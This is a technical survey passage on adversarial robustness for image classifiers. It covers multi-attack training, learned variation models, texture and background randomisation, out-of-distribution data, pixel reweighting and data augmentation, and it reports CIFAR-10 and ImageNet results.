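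Sun and colleagues point out that both strategies can go wrong when one attack is much stronger than the others, because its loss then dominates the training. Their method gives separate weights α to the losses L on clean images, noise, flow attacks and rotations. At each training step, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_i L_i-\alpha_j L_j)^2\big],$$

with the weights adding up to 1 and the weighted losses from the three attacks adding up to a preset value r. This tends to give a large loss a small weight. A higher r puts more emphasis on robustness.

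On CIFAR-10, the new method with r = 3.7 had a clean accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 56.4% for the avg strategy with training noise of 16/255. It also scored 16 points higher against rotation (67.6% vs. 51.4%), but about five points lower against both noise (58.7% vs. 64.1%) and flow attacks (77.6% vs. 82.5%).

The method's name comes from Pareto optimality, where no measure can improve without another getting worse. A better balance doesn't remove the conflict between them. With milder training noise, the method scored 51.7% against noise, while a network trained on noise alone scored 70.2%.

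### Rotated and noisy images

A network that handles a union well can still lose accuracy when the attacker mixes the changes. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who could split one budget between the two, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. Mixing rotation and noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

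A linear classifier shows why mixing two kinds of noise helps an attacker so little. The damage from each kind is proportional to its budget, so the damage from a mixture is an average of the two, which is never more than the larger one. The damage from rotation isn't proportional in this way. Half the allowed rotation may already move the strong feature out of place, leaving half the noise budget to do further damage.

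Rowe and colleagues think the shared budget is too restrictive, because people can't tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with faint noise. They let the attacker use both budgets in full. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with TRADES at the same penalty weight.

| Training | Clean | Rotation and shift | Noise | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
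| Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise only | 84.9% | 18.5% | 53.0% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Union | 84.7% | 77.4% | 50.7% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Composition | 82.8% | 68.0% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Alternating | 83.7% | 76.0% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

The network trained on the union of rotations and pixel noise seems nearly as good as the specialised networks when tested on one change at a time, but its accuracy falls to 14.3% when the attacker uses both. So it has not learned to ignore rotation completely. If it had, adding rotation to pixel noise would not make the attack any harder to resist.

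The alternating scheme picks noise, rotation or both at random for each training image. A network trained this way did much better against the composition than one trained only on compositions. Perhaps the easier examples help the network learn, as the weak noise did in Kamath and colleagues' curriculum. On MNIST the advantage was small, and it disappeared at lower penalty weights. The alternating network still did worse than the specialised networks, by 6.0 points against rotation and 3.6 against noise.

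The 35.3% is probably too high. The attack first finds the worst of 300 rotations and shifts, then adds noise to that one image. An attacker could instead try noise on all 300.

### Several kinds of noise

Recent work on combining different noise bounds has made only modest progress. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations among a network's weights. The paper compares the union accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, including Tramèr and Boneh's approach and a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh that *S2O* builds on.

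| Method | Union accuracy, smaller bounds | Union accuracy, larger bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh (2019) | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and Singh (2024) | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| Jiang and Singh with S2O | 59.9% | 37.5% |

The smaller bounds are 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and the larger are 8/255 and 1.5. The ℓ1 bound is 12 in both cases. Union accuracy almost equals the accuracy against the hardest single attack, so when a classifier labels an image correctly under that attack, it nearly always does so under the other two. Tramèr and Boneh had noticed the same pattern in their networks.

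Resisting all three still lowers accuracy. At the larger bounds, the S2O network reached 74.9% clean accuracy and 43.4% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ noise. With the same architecture, Jin and colleagues report 83.7% and 48.3% after training against ℓ∞ noise alone. The training methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison gives only a rough estimate of the loss.

### A long list of things to ignore

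A developer might correctly list rotation, shifts, noise, brightness and background as irrelevant, but a network may still not learn to ignore all five at once. Testing them one at a time could miss this failure. Five kinds of change can occur in 31 combinations, and even training on each kind separately takes time proportional to the number of kinds.

Tramèr and Boneh's combined CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images but did much worse on new ones, so small network size is not the obvious explanation for the poor results. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they couldn't find features that resist both changes. If so, more varied training images might help more than a larger network.

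Using a separate network for each change is not a complete solution either. Tramèr and Boneh note that rotated CIFAR-10 images are easy to detect because they have black corners. A program could send those images to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on noise. It would be as robust as the specialised networks when each attack is tested separately. But an attacker could rotate an image slightly and then add noise, and the program would send it to the rotation network, which has no resistance to noise.

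It may be more practical to train a classifier to ignore only small rotations and weak noise. Kamath and colleagues' networks had to recognise trucks and horses at every angle, including upside down, and the trade-off was large. With rotations limited to 30 degrees and weaker noise, Tramèr and Boneh's best network was only about five percentage points below what it could have reached if the two goals didn't conflict.

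## What if the irrelevant feature cannot be written as a formula?

A program can rotate a photograph by 20 degrees because a short formula gives the new position of every pixel. No such formula can turn a photograph of a road sign on a sunny day into one of the same sign in a snowstorm, because snow hides parts of the sign, changes the light and covers the ground behind it. Changes in texture and background are just as hard to write as formulas, and they usually alter an image far more than a normal perturbation bound allows.

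A developer can learn changes that have no formula from example photographs, or make them by repainting objects and swapping backgrounds. The developer can also discourage a network from using certain features without altering them, for instance by training it on unrelated images that have no correct answer.

### Learning what snow does to a picture

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a neural network to produce the variation. They write it as G(x, δ), where x is a photograph and δ is a short list of numbers that controls, for example, how heavy the snow is. The classifier's training objective is then

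$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,G(x,\delta),y)\Big].$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ. There, δ has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, while in most of the learned models it has only eight, each between 0 and 1.

Learning G requires two sets of photographs, such as road signs in sunshine and road signs in snow. They don't need labels, and nobody has to photograph the same sign twice. The aim is for G to turn a random sunny photograph and a random δ into a picture that could have come from the snowy set. In symbols, if P_A and P_B are the distributions of sunny and snowy photographs, the aim is

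$$G(x,\delta)\sim P_B\quad\text{when}\quad x\sim P_A,\;\delta\sim P_\Delta.$$

Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an existing image-translation system. Its encoder separates a photograph into content, such as the sign and the street, and everything else, such as the weather. Its decoder rebuilds a picture from the two parts. Keeping the content and replacing the rest with a new δ should give the same scene in different weather.

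Once G is ready, there are three ways to train the classifier. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) makes k randomly varied copies of each photograph and trains on all of them. Model-based robust training (MRT) makes k such copies and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k gradient steps on δ to raise the loss. All three also train on the original photograph.

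The worst-of-10 method for rotations keeps the hardest of ten draws for each image. MRT sounds similar, but its printed pseudocode draws a new δ for every image in a batch, adds up the losses, and keeps the batch of draws with the highest total. Easy and hard draws mostly cancel within a batch. If the losses vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the hardest of ten draws for one image has a loss about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Choosing the hardest of ten batches of 64 images raises the average loss by only about 0.2 of those standard deviations. MRT as printed should therefore behave much like random augmentation.

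### From light snow to a blizzard

CURE-TSR is a dataset of road signs with several kinds of bad conditions, graded from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). Robey and colleagues learned G from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, then trained a classifier with MRT on labelled images at level 0. The networks they compared this classifier with had the advantage of training on labelled images from both levels. The table gives accuracy at level 5, which none of the networks trained on.

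| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixel noise | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

At level 3 the differences were usually smaller. In snow, for example, MRT scored 88.0% and ordinary training 86.5%. The larger gains at level 5 suggest that the classifier learned to ignore bad weather more generally, not only in the amount that G was trained on.

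A learned model can also work on new classes. In another experiment, G learned corruptions from ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier used G while training on fifty other classes. On corrupted images of those fifty classes, MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightness, from 16.3% to 36.0% for frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% for fog.

The comparison with AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes standard alterations, is less reliable. AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions, below the 2% expected from guessing among fifty classes, so something probably went wrong in those runs. On fog it scored 29.1%, better than MDA.

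A developer can also apply one learned model after another to cover combinations of changes that are missing from the training data. On ImageNet photographs that were both brighter and lower in contrast, ordinary training reached 13.6% accuracy, while model-based data augmentation (MDA) with two combined models reached 49.9%.

In seven tests on house numbers and road signs that compared all three algorithms, MAT was best in three, and MRT and MDA in two each. Searching by gradient (MAT) did anywhere from 19 points worse than using random copies (MDA), for contrast on house numbers, to 16.5 points better, for brightness on German road signs. MRT and MDA never differed by more than 2.5 points, as one would expect if MRT hardly searches for difficult cases. So for learned variation, training on the worst case is not reliably better than training on random samples.

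These accuracies are all for shifted images, which come from different conditions than the training set. A network that recognises signs in a blizzard may still fail when someone adds faint pixel noise. Adversarial training on pixel noise also did not reliably improve accuracy on shifted images. It changed accuracy in the seven tests by between −6.3 and +5.7 points and lowered it in four.

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents this work alongside a later method for domain generalisation, in which a classifier trains on data from several sources and has to work on an unseen one. That method also uses MUNIT to learn how the sources differ, for instance how tissue images differ between hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset.

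### Repainted objects and swapped backgrounds

A network can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made fur less useful by creating Stylized-ImageNet. A style-transfer network repaints each ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the main shapes but replaces most of the colours and surface patterns. Each image keeps its label, but the new texture doesn't predict that label because the choice of painting doesn't depend on the class. For photographs, this is the closest equivalent to redrawing x₂ in the artificial task.

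The title *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness* states the paper's main result. "Robustness" here means robustness to distortions such as noise and blur, which are not chosen to fool the network, so the result is only weak evidence of resistance to adversarial perturbations.

When the irrelevant feature is the background, it can be replaced with one from another photograph. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao et al.) does this with ImageNet-9, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. In the Mixed-Same set, each object is cut out and pasted onto a background from a photograph of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it no longer predicts the label. Making these images requires a way to find each object's outline, but not a description of what a forest or a beach looks like.

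Robey and colleagues tested a simpler form of background variation. They learned a model of background colour from MNIST and used it to train classifiers on other sets of small images, which all had blue backgrounds in training and red ones in testing. MRT raised accuracy from 47.9% to 89.1% on handwritten Japanese characters, from 63.5% to 86.1% on E-MNIST's handwritten characters, and from 69.3% to 81.4% on clothing.

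Adversarial training on pixel noise did worse than ordinary training on all five datasets in this experiment, by between 0.2 and 14 points. Learning to ignore small changes to every pixel did not teach the networks to ignore a large change of background. The result isn't evidence that they used colour as a clue to the class, because every training image had a blue background.

### Can adversarial training increase reliance on backgrounds?

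Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that training against pixel perturbations can make a network depend more on backgrounds. They begin with linear regression, where some features determine the target and others, called spurious, only correlate with it. All features and the noise follow bell curves. If σ² is the average squared error without an attack, the average squared error under the worst attack is

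$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

where θ is the list of weights. The attack adds a cost for large weights, and the type of attack decides how to measure them. For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the weights' sizes. For an ℓ2 attack it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and for an ℓ1 attack it is the size of the largest weight.

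Suppose, for example, that the object and the background each provide a number equal to the target. A predictor can use the object alone, with weights (1, 0), or both equally, with weights (½, ½). Both predictors are perfectly accurate as long as the background remains correlated with the object. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the object-only predictor's output by ε, but the mixed predictor's output by only 0.71ε. For an ℓ1 attack of the same size, the shifts are ε and 0.5ε. Adversarial training of either kind therefore favours using the background, because the attacker has to divide the budget between more features.

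An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, so the attack shifts the output of both predictors by ε. But if the background's number is three times as large, a weight of ⅓ is enough to predict the target from it, and the attack shifts the output by only ε/3. The same happens in Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, where x₂ is twice as large as x₁ and the model relies on x₂ instead of x₁ when the bound is high.

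Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks of two sizes, using ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with five bounds for each. On ImageNet-9, they measured the background gap, the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% in the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% in the one trained with an ℓ2 bound of 5.

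Moayeri and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. They trained only a new final layer for each network on these images, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

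The evidence is therefore consistent for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, where five or six out of ten is about what chance would give. Most of the CIFAR-10 results so far concern ℓ∞ training, so the warning may not apply to them. The networks also share architectures and training images, so they are not twenty independent tests.

Lower accuracy might explain some of the effect, because the background is more useful to a network that recognises objects less well. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on two sets of unusual images with their accuracy on ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C, which has corruptions such as blur, robust networks kept about the same share of their normal accuracy as ordinary networks did. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unexpected places, robust networks kept a smaller share than ordinary networks. This suggests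 that the loss isn't only due to robust networks being less accurate in general. However, ObjectNet also varies the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so the result doesn't establish that backgrounds are responsible.

Another of their experiments shows that an irrelevant feature can improve robust accuracy. They gave most CIFAR-10 images from five classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one, then trained ordinary networks. The better the tint predicted the class group, the higher the accuracy under attack, with gains up to four times as large as those on clean images. The test images had the same tints, so the networks could use them as an extra clue that the attacker had to overcome. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy would prefer the network that relied on the tint.

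### Unrelated images with no right answer

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, add images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. This doesn't require naming or altering any particular feature. For example, a CIFAR-10 network would be trained to label a cartoon character 10% cat, 10% frog, 10% truck and so on. They assume that unrelated images share faint, non-robust patterns with the real training images. If so, the network should learn that these patterns don't indicate any class.

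This is more like randomising than it first appears. With c classes, the loss on an unrelated image is

$$-\frac1c\sum_{j=1}^{c}\log p_j(x),$$

which is exactly the average loss the image would have if it received a new random label each time. So, apart from the adversarial perturbations, the method pairs the image's features with labels at random. But it leaves the labelled images alone, and the faint patterns still predict the classes there. As with incomplete redrawing in the artificial task, this weakens a misleading correlation without removing it.

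Lee and colleagues explain the effect with a two-class linear classifier that outputs a probability σ(w·z) from features z. The target probability for an unrelated image is ½, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot z)-\tfrac12\big)\,z.$$

Suppose the image's weak features average η in the direction of one class, and an attacker pushes each of them a further λ in that direction. If the classifier becomes almost certain of that class, the bracket is close to ½ and the gradient for each weak feature is about ½(η + λ), so training reduces its weight. The robust feature averages zero in unrelated images, so only the attacker's push contributes to its gradient, which is at most about ½λ. Training therefore reduces the weak features' weights faster than the robust feature's.

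A real network could satisfy the new loss more easily by learning to recognise cartoons and answering "10% each" for them, while still using faint patterns in photographs of cats. Lee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used the same uniform labels to stop networks from being overconfident about unfamiliar images. We can't determine from the theory how much of the effect arises this way, so the measured accuracies matter more.

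The next table gives results at a bound of about 8/255. AutoAttack combines four attacks and usually finds failures that PGD misses. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.5% | 49.9% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, unrelated images | 86.6% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.2% | 55.7% | 52.8% |
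| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, unrelated images | 86.8% | 59.7% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.8% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, unrelated images | 63.1% | 34.2% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet-10 | Adversarial | 82.8% | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet-10 | Adversarial, unrelated images | 81.9% | 59.0% | 53.8% |

With TRADES, unrelated images improved both clean and robust accuracy. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell slightly, and the gain in robustness shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is less effective against strong targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class.

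The images can be very different from the ones the network has to classify. On CIFAR-10, house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and pictures of fashion products each raised accuracy against 20 steps of PGD by about three points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points. It is hard to explain this by any feature a person would recognise in both cartoons and photographs of trucks. But Lee and colleagues say they can't predict how well a set of unrelated images will work before trying it.

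The method also helped ordinary training when labelled images were scarce. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, it raised clean accuracy from 65.4% to 72.5%. With the full training set, it raised accuracy only from 94.5% to 95.2%, and cartoons or house numbers gave no improvement.

### Perturbing some pixels less than others

Adversarial training normally allows the same maximum change to every pixel, whether it belongs to a horse or the sky behind it. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PART, a method that allows smaller changes to pixels that matter less to the network. It keeps the bound at 8/255 for important pixels and lowers it to 7/255 for the rest.

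PART finds the important pixels with Grad-CAM, which estimates how strongly each area of an image contributes to the score of a class. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map, and PART treats the highlighted areas as important. PART uses normal adversarial training for the first 20 of 80 passes through the training data, because an untrained network's heat map would be of little use.

The idea came from comparing two CIFAR-10 networks. In both, Zhang and colleagues set the perturbation bound to 6/255 in one quarter of every image and 12/255 in the rest. Moving the 6/255 quarter from the bottom right to the top left raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0% and robust accuracy from 46.8% to 47.7%. The total perturbation was the same, so its position seems to matter, although this is only one pair of networks.

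The table compares PART with the same training methods using a uniform bound. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack at 8/255 on every pixel.

| Dataset | Training | Clean, uniform | Clean, PART | Robust, uniform | Robust, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 82.6% | 83.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.2% | 79.4% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.1% | 93.1% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
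| SVHN | TRADES | 88.9% | 91.4% | 52.2% | 53.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 43.5% | 44.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

PART raised clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points with no loss of robust accuracy, a small but real improvement in the trade-off. It gave almost no extra protection against an attacker who also used Grad-CAM and could change the highlighted pixels by 12/255. Under this attack, the accuracy of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of PGD fell from about 44% to 38%, whether or not PART was added.

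Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that PART makes a network concentrate on the important areas, is less convincing, although they show heat maps that cover more of the object. To teach a network to ignore the background, one would vary it more, but PART perturbs it less. By Moayeri and colleagues' reasoning, this should make the network use the background more, because background features become more reliable during training.

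A simpler explanation for the higher clean accuracy is that the network faces a slightly weaker attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy fell by about 1.7 points for each 1/255 added to the bound between 4/255 and 8/255, so lowering the bound by 1/255 for part of the image could plausibly explain a gain of about one point. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering it further raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. However, a smaller bound alone would normally reduce robust accuracy at 8/255 too, so the weaker attack may not be the full explanation. Training a network with the same average bound, but choosing the pixels that get the lower bound at random, would be a useful control.

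### When the wrong thing counts as irrelevant

All these methods depend on a judgement about what doesn't matter, and a mistake in that judgement teaches the classifier to ignore something it needs. With a rotation, a person can tell from the formula which angles are too large. Mistakes are harder to find in a learned model of snow, because the model is a large network.

The way Robey and colleagues learn G allows such mistakes. Suppose 20% of the sunny photographs and 40% of the snowy ones show stop signs. To match the snowy set exactly, G has to turn a quarter of the other signs in the sunny photographs into stop signs. The copies keep their old labels, so the classifier would learn to call some stop signs "yield". Even if the proportions are equal, G could swap two types of sign and still match the snowy set. MUNIT's separation of content from weather makes this less likely, but the photographs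 have no labels that would reveal a swap.

Texture and background can matter as well. Repainting a zebra may remove the stripes that distinguish it from a horse. ImageNet includes classes such as "seashore" and "lakeside", where the scenery is the correct answer, so replacing it makes the label wrong.

Adding unrelated images is risky if some of them are in fact related to the classes. If an extra image has a cat in one corner, its uniform label teaches the network that a cat is no evidence for "cat". PART relies on the network's own heat map, which shows the features the network uses, even if they don't determine the true label. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water, the map will highlight the water as important.

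Robey and colleagues report that better models of variation led to more robust classifiers. A labelled set of real snowy photographs would expose a model that changes the signs, but a developer with many such photographs could train on them directly. Checking the generated images takes fewer labels. People can label a random sample, and the developer can count how often their labels differ from the ones the images inherited. If there are no disagreements in 300 images, the true rate is probably below 1%. This check would catch a G that turns yield signs into stop signs, though it could miss an error that affects only one uncommon type of sign.

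## Do ordinary augmentations and invariance penalties narrow the accuracy gap?

Most work on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy tests classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, a much narrower test than one that includes conditions such as a snowstorm. To reduce the loss of clean accuracy on this test, developers have tried the augmentations that already help ordinary networks and penalties on changes in a network's internal features.

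Robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack or a similarly strong mixture of attacks, except where the text names PGD.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, a network can become less robust on new images while its robust accuracy on the training images still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this in 2020 under the name robust overfitting. It usually begins soon after the training procedure reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Clean accuracy keeps improving on both sets of images, so a developer who watched only that measure would miss the problem.

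Their remedy was early stopping, or keeping the version of the network that does best under attack on a separate set of images. Augmentations such as blanking out patches slowed the decline, but the best version was no more robust than one trained with random crops and early stopping. Two other groups also found that augmentations beyond random crops didn't help, which was surprising because they work very well in ordinary training.

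Random crops make a large difference to robust accuracy. The training program adds a four-pixel border to each image and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square, which shifts the picture slightly. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) measured a robust accuracy of 42.3% without augmentation and 53.7% with crops in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. A convolutional network already treats shifted images in much the same way, so crops probably help mainly by making the training images harder to memorise.

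### Averaging the network over time

Rebuffi and colleagues got other augmentations to work by combining them with weight averaging. Alongside the parameters θ that training updates, the program keeps a running average θ′, which it recalculates after every step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

At τ = 0.999 the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The finished classifier uses θ′.

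Averaging helps because versions of the network from different points in training make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions with about the same robust accuracy from one training run. On 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Combining their predictions would correct some of these errors. Averaging the weights has a similar effect if the network's outputs change roughly linearly with small changes in its weights.

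Averaging helps only if the later versions are as good as the earlier ones, however. With random crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, and the best τ was 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 steps. An augmentation that prevents this decline allows averaging over many more steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues augment the image before they compute the perturbation. Pasting a patch onto an already perturbed image would cover part of the perturbation and weaken the attack.

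They tried several augmentations in this way:

- Cutout blanks out a square.
- CutMix fills the square with part of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas.
- MixUp blends two whole images, and their labels, in a random ratio.
- RandAugment applies operations drawn at random from a list that includes rotations, shears and colour changes.
- AutoAugment uses combinations of such operations that an earlier search had selected for clean accuracy.

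The next table gives results for a 28-layer network with 36 million parameters, trained with TRADES and weight averaging.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 86.65% | 55.46% |
| MixUp | – | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | 86.51% | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | 86.30% | 56.51% |
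| CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% |
| CutMix and the reduced RandAugment | – | 58.09% |

Compared with random crops, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.9, while RandAugment raised robust accuracy by 1.0 and clean accuracy by 2.3. With both methods, clean accuracy was still about nine points below the 95% that ordinary training reaches.

The earlier negative results were correct. Without averaging, a single CutMix network had a robust accuracy of about 52.5%, slightly less than a network trained with crops. Averaging added about five points for CutMix and less than one for crops. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Li and Spratling later disputed that augmentation has to be combined with techniques such as averaging.

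The benefit also depends on the size of the network. In an 18-layer network, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%, trading clean accuracy for robustness. The same happened in a 34-layer network of the same type. Both figures rose in all four wider networks that Rebuffi and colleagues tried.

### Why blending images works less well

Adversarial training is already difficult for a network. If augmentation also makes the images much harder, the network may underfit, meaning that it does poorly even on the training images. MixUp easily causes this. Without averaging, MixUp led to underfitting when the blends were too even and overfitting when they were too close to an original image. With averaging, it did best when most blends closely resembled one of the two originals.

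Cutout and CutMix worked best with large squares, 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of the picture. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp disturbs fine detail everywhere, while CutMix preserves it within each piece.

Tests of RandAugment's individual operations support this explanation. Inverting the colours gave robust accuracy 5.2 or 6.8 points below the median of all the operations, depending on the strength setting. Posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels, gave results up to 4.2 points below the median. Solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels, gave a result 2.2 points below it at one setting. The reduced RandAugment in the table omits these three operations.

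A frog with inverted colours is still recognisably a frog, so most people would accept the original label. But training on such images made the network less robust, so an augmentation can do harm even when it changes only features that are irrelevant to the label.

### What would CutMix tell a network to ignore?

Training on rotated images with their original labels teaches a classifier that the angle doesn't matter. CutMix is harder to interpret this way because it also changes the label. If a patch from a truck photograph covers 40% of a frog picture, the new label is 60% frog and 40% truck, so the network isn't learning to ignore the patch.

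CutMix arguably teaches a network to recognise an object from any part of it, but it can also teach the network to rely on background, because the mixed label depends only on the patch's area. If a patch covering 40% of the image shows only the sky above a truck, the label is still 40% truck, and the network learns to treat sky as evidence for trucks. Randomising over backgrounds is supposed to teach the network to ignore them.

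Operations that do encode an irrelevant feature had no visible effect. Rotation changed robust accuracy by +0.2 or −0.4 points relative to the median operation, and shifts changed it by between −0.4 and +0.8. These tests used 1,024 images, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the tests could have missed small benefits.

### More images or more knowledge?

If CutMix works mainly by making the training set more varied, additional photographs should help even more and reduce the benefit of CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 photographs from outside CIFAR-10 that a classifier had labelled, an approach similar to robust self-training. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The 70-layer network has 267 million parameters.

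| Network | Extra photographs | Random crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | None | 84.3%, 54.4% | 86.2%, 57.5% |
| 28 layers | 500,000 | 89.4%, 63.1% | 89.9%, 62.1% |
| 70 layers | None | 85.3%, 57.1% | 87.3%, 60.1% |
| 70 layers | 500,000 | 90.5%, 65.9% | 92.2%, 66.6% |

With random crops, adding the extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points in both networks, about three times the gain from CutMix without them. With the extra photographs, robust overfitting disappeared, and CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point and raised the larger network's by only 0.7. CutMix therefore seems to help mostly by making up for missing data.

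Invariance may still be important. Half a million photographs show cats and trucks at many angles and in many kinds of light, so a network may learn from them what to ignore without anyone specifying it.

Experiments with generated images help separate the two explanations a little further. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same work, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures, using only CIFAR-10's training images. Adding its pictures to the training set gave a robust accuracy of 63.58%, compared with a previous best of 57.14% without extra data. Combining generated images with hand-designed augmentation gave 64.20%. The best earlier network trained with outside photographs had reached 65.87%.

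The diffusion model's training included no information about which features were irrelevant and no photographs that the classifier lacked. One likely reason for the gain is that its images differ more from the training images than augmented copies do. For 10,000 images from each source, Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the most similar real photograph in CIFAR-10. Ideally, these matches would come from the training and test sets equally often. Matches for the outside photographs were close to evenly split, while images made with MixUp, Cutout and CutMix mostly matched training images.

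### Penalising changes in internal features

TRADES penalises a network when a perturbation changes its output. The penalty can also apply to the network's representation of an image, the list of numbers that one of its inner layers computes. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start with the loss

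$$\alpha L(f(x'),y)+\beta L(f(x),y)+\gamma\,\text{Dist}(z,z'),$$

where x′ is the perturbed image, z and z′ are the representations of x and x′, and α, β and γ are weights. The first two terms reward correct answers on perturbed and clean images, and the last penalises any difference between the representations.

This simple version works poorly, and Waseda and colleagues blame two problems. The first they call gradient conflict. A loss's gradient determines how training changes each parameter, and two losses conflict if an update that reduces one increases the other. The penalty can shrink either by moving z′ towards z, which removes the effect of the attack, or by moving z towards z′, which damages the representation of the clean image. Its gradient is the sum of the two:

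$$\nabla\text{Dist}(z',z)=\nabla\text{Dist}(z',\text{sg}(z))+\nabla\text{Dist}(\text{sg}(z'),z).$$

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating the gradient. Waseda and colleagues keep only the part with sg(z).

The gradient of the full penalty conflicted with that of the classification loss in over 40% of the parameters, but two unrelated gradients would conflict in about half of them. The overall similarity of the gradients was also close to zero, so the full penalty was more unrelated to classification than opposed to it. Testing the parts of the penalty separately gave better evidence of a conflict. The part that moves z towards z′ conflicted strongly with classification, while the part that moves z′ towards z did not.

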